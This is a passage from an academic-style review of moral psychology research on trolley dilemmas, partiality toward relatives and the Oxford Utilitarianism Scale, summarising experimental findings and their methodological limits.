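Kahane argues that someone who would turn the trolley need not be a utilitarian. Under common-sense morality, people have a duty to save lives in an emergency, and saving more lives is better. Its constraints are rarely absolute. Most people think lying is wrong but would lie to stop a murder, and they may think of killing in the same way, though they would need a much stronger reason to kill. Someone who turns the trolley may therefore believe that killing is wrong, that preventing five deaths justifies it in this case, and that parents should always put their own children first.

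A utilitarian should be willing to kill one person to save two, or fifty to save fifty-one. Kahane thinks hardly anyone would agree to this, but he gives no figures. *Moral Hypocrisy on the Basis of Construal Level* offers some support. It reports an experiment in which people became more willing to act as the number of lives saved went up, in both the switch and the footbridge dilemmas. A strict utilitarian would give the same answer whether the act saved two lives or a hundred. If acceptance rises with the number, some people must require a net gain of more than one life before they will kill.

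Another way to test Kahane's objection is to check whether people judge different cases consistently. Someone who rejects all constraints on killing must approve of every sacrifice that saves more lives than it takes, so the proportion of such people can be no higher than the acceptance rate in the least popular case. Even in the Moral Machine sample, only about half accept the sacrifice in the footbridge case. The rate is much lower for the surgeon who could cut up a healthy visitor to save five patients, since according to Kahane almost no one finds that acceptable. A few people may reject the transplant for a utilitarian reason, because they can't help imagining that the secret will get out and frighten patients away from hospitals, but this seems unlikely to explain such a lopsided result.

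The usual questions also make it too easy to count someone as a utilitarian. Utilitarianism implies that one *must* turn the trolley, but many experimenters ask only whether doing so is acceptable. A person who thinks either choice is permissible will say yes. Kahane cites a study in which more reflective people were more likely to call the sacrifice permissible but no more likely to call it required.

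If people who accept the sacrifice do so out of equal concern for everyone, they should also show that concern elsewhere, for instance by thinking that they ought to help strangers abroad. Kahane and his collaborators had found no relation, or a negative one, between accepting the sacrifice and showing such concern. Bago and colleagues checked this in their much larger sample with a questionnaire that measures willingness to harm people for the greater good separately from impartial concern for everyone's welfare. Ratings of the dilemmas correlated at 0.40 to 0.45 with the first measure but only 0.05 to 0.20 with the second. Differences in impartial concern are therefore associated with at most 4% of the variation in ratings (0.20 squared). This positive relation fits the utilitarian reading slightly better than Kahane's results did, but it is far too weak to infer impartiality from someone's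 answer to a trolley dilemma.

Some people might even accept the sacrifice because they care less about others. Those with strong psychopathic traits approve of it more often than average, and Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, think it much more likely that such people don't mind doing harm than that they are unusually devoted to the general welfare. Refusals are just as ambiguous, because refusing always means doing nothing. Gawronski and Ng imagine a man about to fall off the footbridge into the path of the trolley, where his body would save the five, and you could grab his arm to stop him. Someone with a strong sense of duty to the person beside them would pull him back, while someone who prefers not to get involved would let him fall. Both would refuse to push him in the original case.

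Gawronski and Ng try to separate these motives by giving people several versions of each dilemma. The versions differ in whether acting does more good than harm and in whether a moral norm forbids the action or calls for it. They use the pattern of answers to estimate how much a person responds to consequences, responds to norms, and simply prefers inaction. When American participants retook the test a month later, their scores for consequences and norms were fairly stable, with correlations above 0.8, but their scores for inaction were not. Quinlan and Cohen object that the method still assumes that people trying to bring about the best consequences never misjudge which answer would do so.

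These tests do not refute Kahane's objection, which weakens one common argument that ordinary people are partly utilitarian. But the experiments do show that most people set aside the constraint against killing in at least one case, partly because of the number of lives at stake.

### Larger numbers and smaller harms

Sacrificing one life to save five is the easiest kind of aggregation to accept, because each of the five stands to lose as much as the one does. We can't tell from people's answers to the standard trolley dilemmas whether they also think that curing enough headaches is worth more than saving a life. Some philosophers reject that conclusion but would still save the five.

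Even when all the harms are deaths, the effect of larger numbers is unclear. Trémolière and Bonnefon compared dilemmas in which killing one person would save five with dilemmas in which it would save 500, while participants remembered either a simple or a complicated pattern of dots. With five lives at stake, people remembering a complicated pattern accepted the killing less often than those remembering a simple one. With 500 at stake, the pattern made no difference. Quinlan and Cohen explain that other researchers looked at the same data and noticed that the increase from five to 500 mattered only to people with the complicated pattern. Those with the simple pattern, who had more attention to spare, were about as willing to kill to save five as to save 500. This fits badly with the finding that willingness rises with the number saved, unless most people who would kill to save some number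 of lives would already do so to save five.

The severity of the harm seems to matter less than one might expect, as long as everyone faces the same harm. When Jiang and Harvey replaced death with a severe injury that had no life-changing consequences, participants were just as willing to act. A utilitarian would predict this, since five injuries are worse than one, just as five deaths are. Someone who follows a rule against hurting innocent people would also predict it, since the rule covers both injury and death.

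To learn how people add up small harms, researchers need dilemmas in which the harms are unequal, such as one that Gawronski and Ng describe. A hospital director can stop a virus from spreading only by giving an infected student a drug that will kill her, because she has an immune deficiency. In one version the virus is deadly to children and the elderly, and in the other it causes severe stomach cramps. Gawronski and Ng assume that the deaths outweigh the student's life but the cramps do not. Most readers will agree, but a utilitarian would first need to know how many people would get cramps, which the story leaves out. A participant who would kill the student to prevent the deaths but not the cramps is therefore scored as sensitive to consequences, though they may have refused to add up the small harms, as utilitarianism requires.

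A better test would keep the student's death fixed and raise the number of people with cramps from a hundred to a million and then to a billion. If people add up harms as utilitarians do, more of them should eventually accept her death as the number rises. If the share who accept it doesn't change, that would suggest that people don't think small harms can add up to a large one. However, people also find it hard to grasp the difference between a million sufferers and a billion, and that alone could produce the same result. Researchers could check by asking how many cases of cramps would be worse than one moderately serious injury, such as a broken leg. People who give a number for the broken leg, but say that no number of cramps could be worse than a death, would seem to be rejecting the trade on principle.

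### A relative on the side track

In *Evolution and the Trolley Problem*, Bleske-Rechek, Nelson and colleagues (2010) varied who was on the side track in the switch dilemma. They approached 652 people at an American farmers' market and gave each of them one of 32 versions. The person on the side track was male or female, was 2, 20, 45 or 70 years old, and was either a stranger or a relative. The dilemma always described those on the main track only as "five people". Participants had to answer the question "Would you flip the switch in this situation?" as quickly as they could.

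Biologists measure how closely two people are related by the share of genes they have in common through descent. This share is one half between parent and child and between full siblings. The researchers expected people to protect relatives more as this share rose, because evolution favours those who help their kin.

| Person on the side track | Relatedness | Would flip the switch |
|---|---|---|
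| Stranger | 0 | 77.4% |
| Cousin, great-uncle or great-aunt | 0.125 | 51.8% |
| Uncle, aunt, nephew, niece, grandparent or half-sibling | 0.25 | 47.4% |
| Parent, child, brother or sister | 0.5 | 34.3% |

The proportion willing to flip the switch is 43 percentage points lower when the person killed is one of the closest relatives rather than a stranger. With roughly 165 people in each group, chance could have moved that figure by about ten points in either direction, so the effect is clearly real. The five-life benefit and the physical act are the same in every row, which makes the experiment a cleaner comparison than Godwin's fire, where the choice was between a relative and a celebrated author.

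It also gives Kahane stronger evidence than any questionnaire. Out of every hundred people, 77 gave the "utilitarian" answer when the person to be killed was a stranger. If we assume that people who would spare a stranger would also spare a close relative, then 43 of those 77 would have refused to kill a parent, child or sibling. On that assumption, more than half of the apparent utilitarians are partial to their relatives.

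On the same assumption, about 34 out of a hundred people would flip the switch no matter who would be killed, 43 would flip it if the person killed were a stranger but not if they were a close relative, and 23 would never flip it.

Some of the 34 may still be partial, since a woman who thinks her brother's life is worth four strangers' lives would sacrifice him to save five. The 23 may also include impartial people, because anyone who believes that one must never kill an innocent bystander will refuse in every version, even if they care about all six people equally.

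The remaining 43 treat relatives differently. If they cared only about the number of lives, weighted by closeness, each would have to count a close relative as at least five strangers. But they may also give some weight to the constraint against killing. Suppose a man would turn the trolley towards a stranger only if that saved at least four people, and he gives his brother one and a half times the weight of a stranger. He would turn it towards his brother only to save at least six people, so he refuses when there are five. In the experiment he gives the same answers as a man who would let a whole city die to save his brother. The drop therefore shows that many people give some extra weight to relatives, but we can't conclude that they count a relative as five strangers or more, and we can't set an upper limit without testing cases with more people on the main track.

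Participants in this experiment had to decide whether to *kill* their relative, whereas the father with one boat had to decide whom to rescue. Some of those who refused to kill their sister might still have rescued five drowning strangers instead of her. Others might have turned a trolley away from their sister and onto five strangers, a choice the experiment didn't offer. People who would do that are letting partiality override the constraint against killing, while for those who would only refuse to flip the switch, partiality and the constraint both favor refusing.

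The percentages do not fall in proportion to genetic relatedness either. More than half of the drop occurs between strangers and cousins. The next group, which included half-brothers and grandmothers, differs from the cousins' group by only four points, which could easily be due to chance. Perhaps people picture a particular face for any relative, but not for the five people on the main track.

A second study by Bleske-Rechek and colleagues supports this idea. They gave 956 university students a more detailed version of the dilemma, in which the person on the side track was sometimes the student's current romantic partner. Among students in a relationship, 74.5% would sacrifice someone of the opposite sex, but only 24.8% would sacrifice their partner. Among single students, who had to imagine having a partner, 50% would sacrifice the partner. The difference between single students and those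 in a relationship suggests that people are much less willing to sacrifice a partner when they have an actual person to picture and love. Partners are not relatives, so shared genes can't explain this reluctance, though the researchers point out that a partner matters to reproduction in other ways.

The results are limited evidence about parents, because only about forty participants read a version with their own son or daughter on the track, and the child was always two years old. Some participants were as young as 15 and had to imagine having a child. The potential victim's age also made a large difference. Across strangers and relatives together, 34.0% would sacrifice a two-year-old, compared with 56.2% for a 20-year-old and 62.0% for a 70-year-old. (A regression table in the article gives the effect of a two-year-old the opposite sign, but the percentages and the text agree.) Someone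 who refuses to send the trolley towards their small daughter may therefore be showing the reluctance most people feel about killing any toddler, plus an unknown amount of parental partiality.

The wording of the question also limits the conclusions. Participants said what they would do, rather than what they ought to do, after a few seconds' thought at a market. A father's "No" could therefore reflect any of three attitudes. He might believe that he ought to save the five and blame himself for being too weak to do it, which is compatible with utilitarianism. He might think that morality excuses him from doing it, which amounts to an option, or that doing it would betray his daughter, which amounts to a special obligation.

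Petrinovich, O'Neill and Jorgensen had already reported a bias towards relatives in trolley dilemmas in 1993. As Bleske-Rechek and colleagues note, that study gave each participant several versions. This design can show that the same person treats a relative and a stranger differently, which a comparison between groups can only suggest. But it also lets participants see what the experimenter is changing, and they may adjust their answers to appear loving or fair-minded. Comparisons within participants and between groups have opposite weaknesses, and both found the bias, so neither method is likely to have produced it by itself.

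### One brother or five

Kurzban and colleagues asked 1,290 participants whether they would kill one person to save five others in a trolley dilemma. The six people were all strangers, all friends, or all brothers. Participants were more willing to kill one brother to save five brothers, or one friend to save five friends, than to kill one stranger to save five strangers.

A utilitarian has no reason to treat the versions differently, since in each one person dies and five are saved. Partiality on its own doesn't explain the result either. If a brother counts ten times as much as a stranger, the loss and the gain are both ten times as great, so the ratio between them stays the same.

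The result makes sense if people add up the value of the lives and weigh the total against an objection to killing that does not grow as fast as their affection. Suppose someone values a stranger's life at two units and a brother's at three, and their objection to killing anybody is worth ten. Killing one stranger to save five brings a net gain of four lives, or eight units, which is less than the objection. With brothers, the net gain is twelve units, which is more. The numbers are arbitrary, but any similar set would have the same effect.

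So people do seem to aggregate, at least when the lives belong to those they love. This counts against the idea that family members have a value that can't be added or traded. It also helps to interpret the farmers' market experiment, where many people may have refused simply because killing a brother is too horrible, whatever it achieves. If that were the main reason, they should also refuse when five other brothers are at stake. People were more willing to act in that case, which suggests that in the original experiment it mattered that the people on the main track were strangers. It also suggests that willingness to sacrifice one for five is a poor sign of impartial concern, since it was greatest when people were choosing among their own brothers.

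Other explanations are possible. People may assume that a brother would agree to die for the rest of the family, while a stranger has made no such commitment. An experimenter could test this by stating that the brother on the side track is begging to be spared. People may also feel entitled to make such a decision for their own family but not for strangers. Some of the extra willingness may be self-interest, since a man loses far more when five of his brothers die than when five strangers do.

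## Questionnaires that separate impartial concern from willingness to harm

Kahane and colleagues designed a questionnaire based on a two-dimensional model of utilitarian thinking. The first dimension is impartial beneficence, or promoting everyone's well-being equally, even at a personal sacrifice. The second is acceptance of instrumental harm, or harming someone as a means to a greater good. A person can be high in one and low in the other. For example, someone who would never push a man off a footbridge might still give half their salary to strangers overseas, which questions about trolleys alone would not reveal. Options and special obligations conflict with impartial beneficence, while constraints conflict with instrumental harm.

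Unlike the usual trolley dilemmas, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale questionnaire addresses partiality directly. But only one of its nine statements is about favouring people one is close to, so we can't infer how partial a person is from their score.

### The nine statements

The researchers collected more than 200 items, mostly variants of trolley dilemmas, from earlier studies. They added others from the philosophical literature and cut the list to 94. Eleven moral philosophers, including Peter Singer, then commented on how well each statement distinguished utilitarians from everyone else. On Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, 960 people rated the remaining 77 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

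The researchers used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that people tend to answer alike. They identified four groups and kept two. They dropped a group about lying and promises because few people think lying is always wrong. They dropped another about traditional rules, on matters such as sex and punishment, because many non-utilitarians also reject those rules.

Three of the five statements on impartial beneficence are about giving something up. One says that a person must sacrifice a leg if that is the only way to save someone else's life in an emergency. Another says that we should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone whose kidneys have failed, and a third says that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't really need when good charities could use it. The fourth statement says that failing to help a person is as bad as harming them. The fifth, which is about partiality,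 says that people should care equally about everyone on the planet and should not favour those physically or emotionally close to them.

The four statements on instrumental harm say that:

- it is right to harm an innocent person when several others can be helped in no other way;
- a short period of political oppression is justified if nothing else will secure people's happiness;
- one may torture an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds;
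- innocent people must sometimes die as collateral damage so that more can live.

The last of these fits the label poorly because collateral damage is a side effect. Someone who would turn the trolley in the switch dilemma, but would never use a person as a means, could agree with that statement.

The researchers also tried a statement much closer to the philosophers' cases about families, that it would be morally better to save three strangers' children than one's own child. They removed it because it overlapped with the more general statement about favouring people close to us and had the weakest statistical link to the group of statements at that stage. Removing it made the scale more coherent but left no statement about parents and children.

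On average, people disagreed slightly with both sets of statements. The first sample averaged 3.75 for impartial beneficence and 3.37 for instrumental harm, where 4 is neutral. A second sample of 282 people averaged 3.65 and 3.31. In the first sample, 39% scored above 4 on impartial beneficence and 27% on instrumental harm. Only 5% averaged 5 or more across all nine statements.

These averages can hide strong partiality. Suppose a father gives a 6 to the statements about the leg, the kidney, the money and failing to help, but a 1 to the statement about not favouring people close to him. His average for impartial beneficence is 5, which puts him in the top 16% of respondents. This is possible because the statement about partiality is only loosely related to the others. In the first sample, the attitude that the five statements have in common accounted for about 61% of the variation in answers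 about the kidney, but only 19% of the variation in answers about partiality (the squares of 0.78 and 0.44). A low score is just as hard to interpret, because it may come from someone who puts family first or from someone with no family who thinks people aren't morally required to sacrifice a leg.

### Who agrees with which part

The two scores were almost unrelated among lay people, with a correlation of 0.04 in the first sample and 0.14 in the second, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Whether someone would allow torture to stop a bomb is therefore very little help in predicting whether they think people should give away a kidney.

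The two scores also go with different traits. These are the correlations in the second sample:

| Trait or answer | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Empathic concern (sympathy for people in trouble) | 0.33 | −0.16 |
| Identification with all humanity | 0.33 | −0.19 |
| Religiosity | 0.15 | −0.06 |
| Subclinical psychopathy | −0.09 | 0.30 |
| Amount of an imaginary $100 bonus given to charity | 0.40 | 0.03 |
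| Enjoyment of hard thinking | 0.06 | −0.03 |

With 282 people, a correlation between about −0.12 and 0.12 could easily be due to chance. None of the correlations is large, since even 0.33 means that one measure accounts for only 11% of the variation in the other. But people who feel more sympathy, or feel closer to people all over the world, tend to endorse impartial beneficence and reject instrumental harm. People with more "subclinical" psychopathy, meaning callous and selfish traits without a diagnosis, are readier to accept harm but no more concerned for strangers. This supports Kahane's earlier complaint that willingness to sacrifice someone in a trolley dilemma is a poor sign of concern for the general good.

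The result for religion is not very surprising. Religions teach people to love strangers and give up their possessions, so a devout person can agree with much of the impartial beneficence scale. Many religious thinkers have denounced utilitarianism, but mostly for permitting harm and ignoring moral rules.

Kahane and colleagues think these results help explain why utilitarianism has so few followers. A warm-hearted person who likes the idea of caring for everyone is also likely to be repelled by the idea of torturing an innocent man.

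Moral philosophers answered differently. Among 81 academics and graduate students, the correlation between the two scores was 0.75. Studying philosophy may lead people to connect the two parts, because anyone who thinks only total well-being matters has no reason to accept a separate rule against harm. Alternatively, people who already accept both parts, or reject both, may be more likely to study philosophy. The correlation was about the same for graduate students (0.74) as for more senior philosophers (0.78), so if training is responsible, it must have its effect early. The correlation is probably also higher than it would be among philosophers in general, because the researchers deliberately recruited from institutions that lean towards utilitarianism and institutions that lean against it, and sampling from both ends strengthens a correlation.

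### Intuition and reason

According to the dual-process account, intuition opposes pushing the man and deliberation favours it. People can easily generalise this into the claim that intuition is anti-utilitarian. Capraro, Everett and Earp tested that broader claim in *Priming intuition disfavors instrumental harm but not impartial beneficence*, which reports three online experiments with 970 participants in total.

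The researchers told half the participants that many people believe emotion (or, in the second experiment, intuition) leads to good decisions, and asked them to rely on it when rating the nine statements. They gave the other half the same message about reason. Participants asked to rely on reason accepted instrumental harm more, by 0.73, 0.45 and 0.46 points in the three experiments. On impartial beneficence, the two groups never differed by more than 0.13 points, and the direction of the difference varied. The difference between the effects on the two dimensions fell just short of significance in the second experiment (p = 0.076) but was clear in the third, which was the largest.

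The broad claim therefore looks wrong. Relying on intuition goes with greater reluctance to harm people, but these experiments provide no evidence that it makes people less impartial, or that a few minutes of reasoning makes them more so. This may disappoint utilitarians who regard partiality as a gut reaction that careful thought should correct. Capraro and colleagues suggest that favouring friends and family was so useful to our ancestors that the tendency is hard to change through deliberation. Opposing intuitions might also cancel out, if sympathy for a patient with kidney failure raises a person's score and fear of the operation lowers it.

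The finding about harm is less secure than its consistency suggests. No group answered without instructions, so we can't tell whether intuition lowered acceptance of harm or reason raised it. If intuition lowered it, we would expect the intuition groups to score below people who had received no instructions. But they averaged between 3.54 and 4.00, and Kahane and colleagues' participants, who had no such instructions, averaged about 3.3 to 3.4. (These were different people at a different time, so the comparison is rough.)

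Participants could also guess what the experimenters expected. Someone who has just promised to be logical may suppose that a logical person would torture one man to save hundreds, but have no idea whether a logical person would donate a spare kidney. That alone could produce the observed pattern. Capraro and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but point out that less obvious methods, such as time pressure, have had similar effects on trolley judgements, though the evidence for those effects is mixed.

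We also learn little about parents from the experiments, because only one of the five statements in the average is about favouring people close to us. A change in people's views on that would hardly change the average.

### Translations and critics

Bago and colleagues gave the Oxford scale to the participants in their trolley study. In *Structural Validity Evidence for the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale Across 15 Languages*, Oshiro, McAuliffe and colleagues used those answers to check whether the English version and 14 translations measure the same thing. In eight translations, the statements did not group as they do in English. No translation passed the usual test for comparing average scores with the English version. The problem was worst in Chinese and Russian, whose speakers would tend to answer the kidney statement differently from English speakers with the same underlying concern for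 strangers. A low average in one country is therefore poor evidence that people there are more partial.

Oshiro and colleagues also found that people answered the statements within each dimension rather inconsistently. Reliability, which measures this consistency from 0 to 1, was mostly between 0.5 and 0.7, and researchers usually want at least 0.8. Inconsistent answers make correlations look weaker than they are. Correcting for a reliability of 0.6 would raise the highest correlation Bago and colleagues found between impartial beneficence and trolley ratings from 0.20 to about 0.26, which is still weak.

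More recent translations have done better. Pascual-Soler, Berrios-Riquelme and colleagues (2025), in *Oxford Utilitarianism Scale*, tested a Spanish version on 3,427 people in Spain, Chile and Colombia. They found the same two dimensions, and the scale worked similarly in all three countries. Ambrasė, Hendrickx and colleagues (2025), in *The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale*, also found two dimensions in a sample of 378 mostly young Germans. Women scored higher than men on impartial beneficence. A second sample, surveyed after the Covid-19 pandemic, agreed less with the impartial beneficence statements than the first had in 2019. But the samples contained different people, and the views of 39 others surveyed both during and after the pandemic were stable. Ambrasė and colleagues also note that the correlations with empathy were reversed in the Turkish version, so the link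 between sympathy and impartial concern may not hold everywhere.

In *Measuring Impartial Beneficence*, Mihailov (2021) argues that the impartial beneficence statements don't specifically identify utilitarians, because Kantian ethics also calls for impartial concern for the well-being of all human beings. Kahane and colleagues found that self-described consequentialist philosophers scored higher on these statements than self-described deontologists, who believe in duties that don't depend on consequences. But only four of the 22 deontologists were Kantians, far too few to test Mihailov's objection. If he is right, a high score is weaker evidence that someone is a utilitarian. It could still be evidence that they reject partiality, since a Kantian who agreed that people shouldn't favour those close to them would also be rejecting it.

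### Agreeing with a sentence and saving a daughter

Suppose a mother agrees with the statement that people should not favour those who are close to them. A researcher then describes the rising tide and the two rocks, and she says she would save her daughter rather than two strangers' children. She may have agreed because the statement sounded fair, and would change her mind once she thought of her daughter. She may have taken it to mean that every child's life matters equally, which she thinks is compatible with each parent rescuing their own. Or she may believe that she ought to save the two and know that she wouldn't. She accepts what utilitarianism requires of her only in this last case, though she fails to live up to it.

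Disagreeing with the sentence is also ambiguous. A father who disagrees denies that it is wrong to favour people he is close to, but he may think favouring them is permissible or that it is his duty. He may value his daughter as much as two strangers or as much as a thousand, but the strongest answer he can give in either case is "strongly disagree".

Kahane and colleagues compared scores on impartial beneficence with judgements about three cases: making sacrifices for distant strangers, making sacrifices to spare animals from harm, and giving to charity at home or abroad. The correlation was 0.50, which is fairly strong for a short questionnaire. But none of the cases involved a choice between a relative and strangers, so the result does not show how well the score predicts what people think a parent should do.

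In *People Who Identify with All of Humanity*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring how people rank those near them against outsiders. They asked 301 people in China to place 18 kinds of people, including refugees, at one of four levels of moral concern, and calculated the gap between the innermost group and those on the fringes. The more participants identified with all humanity, the smaller the gap (a correlation of −0.37). In a later study, they found that this was partly because such people scored higher on impartial beneficence.

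Differences in the gap came mostly from how people rated outsiders. The gap correlated at −0.89 with concern for people on the fringes, but only 0.19 with concern for the innermost group. People with small gaps therefore mainly rated strangers higher, and rated those closest to them hardly any lower. But the task didn't force them to choose between strangers and those closest to them. A woman who puts both her daughter and a refugee at the highest level has no gap between the two, even if she would always save her daughter first.

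## Experiments on how people judge those who favour their family

Several teams of psychologists have told people about someone who helped either a relative or a stranger, and asked what they thought of that person. They asked about someone else's choice because a father who says he would save his daughter before two strangers may be stating a duty or just admitting a weakness. When he judges another father, his own daughter is not at stake and he has no behaviour of his own to excuse, so his answer is more likely to be a moral judgement.

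### A cousin and a stranger down the hall

McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020), in *What We Owe to Family*, ran five experiments of this kind with Americans. They begin the paper with Peter Singer, who spent more on his mother's care than his own arguments allowed, and wonder how people would have judged him if he had not. In one of their stories, John helps a woman move her furniture into a flat down the hall. She is either a stranger or a cousin he has not seen or spoken to in years. In another version, both the stranger and the cousin are moving in, and John helps only one of them.

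The 209 participants in the first experiment read eight such stories and rated each helper as a person from 1 (extremely bad) to 7 (extremely good). When only one person needed help, those who helped a stranger averaged 6.27 and those who helped a relative averaged 6.07. But when both needed help, those who chose the relative averaged 5.35 and those who chose the stranger averaged 4.91.

Both results make sense if people think that John owes his cousin some help and owes the stranger none. Carrying the cousin's furniture is then partly just what he ought to do, while carrying the stranger's goes beyond his duty and earns a little more credit. When both women need help, choosing the stranger is still generous but leaves his duty to his cousin undone, whereas choosing his cousin neglects no duty.

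Nothing in the story suggests that either woman needs help more, so a utilitarian would have no reason to prefer one choice to the other. Participants did prefer one, which is evidence of partiality. But as with Williams's drowning wife, the choice doesn't show how strong the partiality is. The differences are also small. Even people who passed over a relative scored well above the neutral point of 4. Leaving someone without help lowered the helper's score by about 0.7 points even when he had chosen the relative, which is more than the difference between the two choices.

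The extra credit for helping a stranger is less well supported than the preference for people who chose their relative, which appeared in all five experiments. The extra credit appeared in the first two, but in the next three, which used ordinary situations, it was too small to distinguish from chance, and McManus and colleagues detected it only by pooling the data.

In the later experiments, some characters helped nobody. For example, John sees the new tenant arrive but stays in his flat and plays video games. The 305 participants in the fourth experiment gave their ratings on scales from 1 to 9, with 5 as neutral. They also rated whether the person had violated an obligation (1) or fulfilled one (9).

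| What the person did | Goodness, stranger | Goodness, relative | Obligation, stranger | Obligation, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped the only person in need | 7.73 | 7.63 | 6.52 | 6.89 |
| Helped this person and not the other | 5.80 | 6.35 | 5.20 | 6.27 |
| Ignored the only person in need | 4.80 | 4.28 | 4.88 | 4.30 |

Participants rated people who ignored a stranger close to neutral on both scales, and people who ignored a relative clearly below neutral. That is what we would expect if participants believed in a duty to relatives. However, people who helped a stranger instead of their relative scored 5.20 for obligation, so on average participants did not think they had violated one. John's cousin gets no more help when John helps a stranger than when he plays video games, yet participants rated John 1.5 points higher for goodness when he helped the stranger. They seem to have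 treated the duty to a cousin as one consideration among others, which helping somebody else can largely make up for, rather than as a strict rule of "family first".

McManus and colleagues checked whether participants rated John lower only because few people would behave as he did. They found that ratings of obligation still predicted ratings of goodness after controlling for how typical and expected the behaviour was. But the same participants gave all these ratings together, so someone who disliked John could have rated him lower on every scale.

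The averages also don't show how many people think this way. In a later dissertation, *From Moral Psychology to Methods Morale*, McManus (2023) analysed participants individually and concluded that the hypothesis consistently described only a minority of them. A minority could produce the 0.44-point gap in the first experiment, for example if 44 people in a hundred rated the person who chose the relative one point higher and the other 56 saw no difference.

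### From cousins to children

The researchers deliberately chose long-lost relatives. People may think John should help a cousin he sees every week because he is fond of her or because she once helped him, and neither reason applies to a cousin he has lost touch with. The most distant relative in the stories was a second cousin's child. McManus and colleagues call this a conservative test and expect larger effects for closer family.

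That is probably right about children, but a parent's duty may differ from a cousin's in kind as well as in strength. A small child depends on his parents, who usually chose to have or raise him, and if they don't feed him, perhaps nobody will. None of this is true of John and his cousin. People might give a mother no credit for feeding her son but condemn her severely for failing to. If so, the small differences in these experiments would be a poor guide to how people judge parents. The stakes in the experiments were also low, since a woman whose cousin won't carry her sofa can ask someone else.

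Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments*, give another reason to doubt that people judge parents differently from cousins just because parents are closer genetic relatives. They asked 423 Americans what various relationships ought to involve, such as care, returning favours or obedience. Participants strongly expected care between parents and children under 18. Another 1,320 people then rated how wrong certain everyday failings, such as walking away from someone who is crying, would be within one of ten relationships. What people expected of a relationship predicted how wrong they found the failings in it, but genetic relatedness did not. So people would probably judge a father more harshly than a cousin for walking away from a crying child, because they expect fathers to care for their children. Nobody in these stories had to neglect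 a stranger to comfort a relative, so the results do not show how much the stranger's need would matter.

### A professor with a relative in her class

In the fifth experiment by McManus and colleagues, half the 388 participants read about people whose jobs required them to be impartial. In one story, Debbie, a professor, gets emails from two students who want to meet on their only day off to discuss graduate school. One is a stranger and the other is her cousin's daughter. She arranges to meet one and does not reply to the other.

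Participants thought better of the professor who met the stranger than of the one who met a relative, rating them 4.65 and 4.30 out of 7. The other half of the participants read ordinary stories like John's and again preferred those who chose their relative, by 5.33 to 4.56. When only one student wrote and the professor turned her down, whether the two were related made no difference to the ratings.

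Debbie's job gives her a duty to the stranger that John does not have. If that were the only difference, her duties to the two students might be equal, or her duty to her relative might still be stronger. Participants' preference for the stranger suggests that they also thought a professor should not let family ties influence her, and that they suspected her of favouritism when she met her relative.

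This is a non-utilitarian kind of impartiality, since meeting either student does about the same amount of good. Common-sense morality has always allowed for it. Even Mencius's Shun would not use his office to stop his father's arrest.

### One relative against many strangers

In *The costs of being consequentialist*, Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018) made the choice harder by giving the strangers more to gain. They ran four studies with 2,086 participants in total. In the first, some participants read about Susan, who has won $2,000 and can either pay for her grandson's car repairs or buy mosquito nets for families at risk of malaria. Others read about Janet, an engineer, who can spend a weekend either cheering up her lonely mother or rebuilding houses for families who lost theirs in a flood.

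Overall, 63% of participants said the woman should have chosen her relative: 81% of those who read about Susan's money and 55% of those who read about Janet's time. (The overall figure is below the midpoint of 68%, presumably because more people read about Janet.) The three later studies changed the charity to polio vaccination and the sum to $500, and between 79% and 85% of participants still thought the money should go to the grandson.

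Large majorities favoured the relative, even though he only needed a car repair and the alternative was protection from a dangerous disease. The choice resembles the one between piano lessons and malaria prevention. Some people may have doubted that the charity would use the money well, which would give even a utilitarian a reason to fix the car. It is also unclear why the result for time was so much closer. People may be less partial with their time than with their money, or they may have been influenced by the fact that the flood victims live in Janet's region and her mother could perhaps wait a week.

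Participants had to pick one answer, so even those who thought both choices acceptable had to say what Susan "should" do. When Everett and colleagues asked separately how wrong each choice would be, participants generally did not think either was morally wrong. Most of the 81% therefore seem to have recommended the car repair without condemning the alternative.

The researchers then told participants what the woman had decided and why, and asked for ratings from 1 to 7. These are some of the averages from the first study:

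| Rating | Helped the relative | Helped the strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 6.55 | 4.64 |
| Good as a friend | 6.10 | 5.05 |
| Good as a spouse | 6.09 | 4.90 |
| Moral | 5.91 | 5.93 |
| Good as a boss | 5.33 | 5.33 |
| Good as a political leader | 4.53 | 5.13 |

The results for loyalty, friendship and marriage appeared in all four studies. Participants preferred the impartial woman as a political leader in the first study and people who shared her view in the second, but they showed no such preference in the third and fourth. The tie on morality is also somewhat uncertain, because participants in the fourth study rated the person who favoured the grandson slightly higher, by 5.40 to 5.06, on a measure that combined morality and trustworthiness.

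Even so, people are much more lenient towards impartial helpers than towards those who would kill for the greater good. In the second study, someone who approved of killing one person to save several scored 4.37 for morality, while someone who rejected it scored 5.55. When people gave an opinion on the family dilemmas, those who favoured impartial help scored 5.04 and those who rejected it scored 5.10. Breaking a moral constraint damages someone's reputation for morality far more than denying a special obligation, at least when the relative misses out only on a repaired car or some company.

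### When impartial people seem less moral

Hughes's *In a moral dilemma, choose the one you love* (2017) reports four studies involving both life-or-death and everyday situations. In the first three, participants rated an impartial person as less moral than one who favoured a loved one, mainly because they inferred that the impartial person lacked empathy and compassion. In the fourth, participants accepted breaking a relationship obligation as moral if there was a strong justification.

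That exception may explain why people judged Susan so favourably. She could help more people by giving the money away, and gave this as her reason. John had no comparable reason for helping a stranger and leaving his cousin on the stairs. If this explanation is right, people object less to impartiality itself than to neglecting a relative without good reason.

But people don't always judge helpers more favourably for doing more good. In the preprint of *Biased Benevolence*, Law, Campbell and Gaesser (2019) found that people generally approved of helping others, whether socially close or distant, when nobody had to go without. They approved less when the helper gave socially distant people resources that someone closer could have used, even though the distant people stood to gain more. The published version adds that such helpers seemed to have worse relationships, and that people cooperated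 with them less.

These results conflict less with those of Everett and colleagues than they appear to, because Law and colleagues asked whether the act was acceptable, whereas Everett and colleagues asked whether the person was moral. Someone can think that Susan should have paid for the repairs and still admire her for caring about children with malaria. In Everett and colleagues' fourth study, participants thought that the person who favoured the charity had more altruistic motives.

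### Why people might choose partial partners

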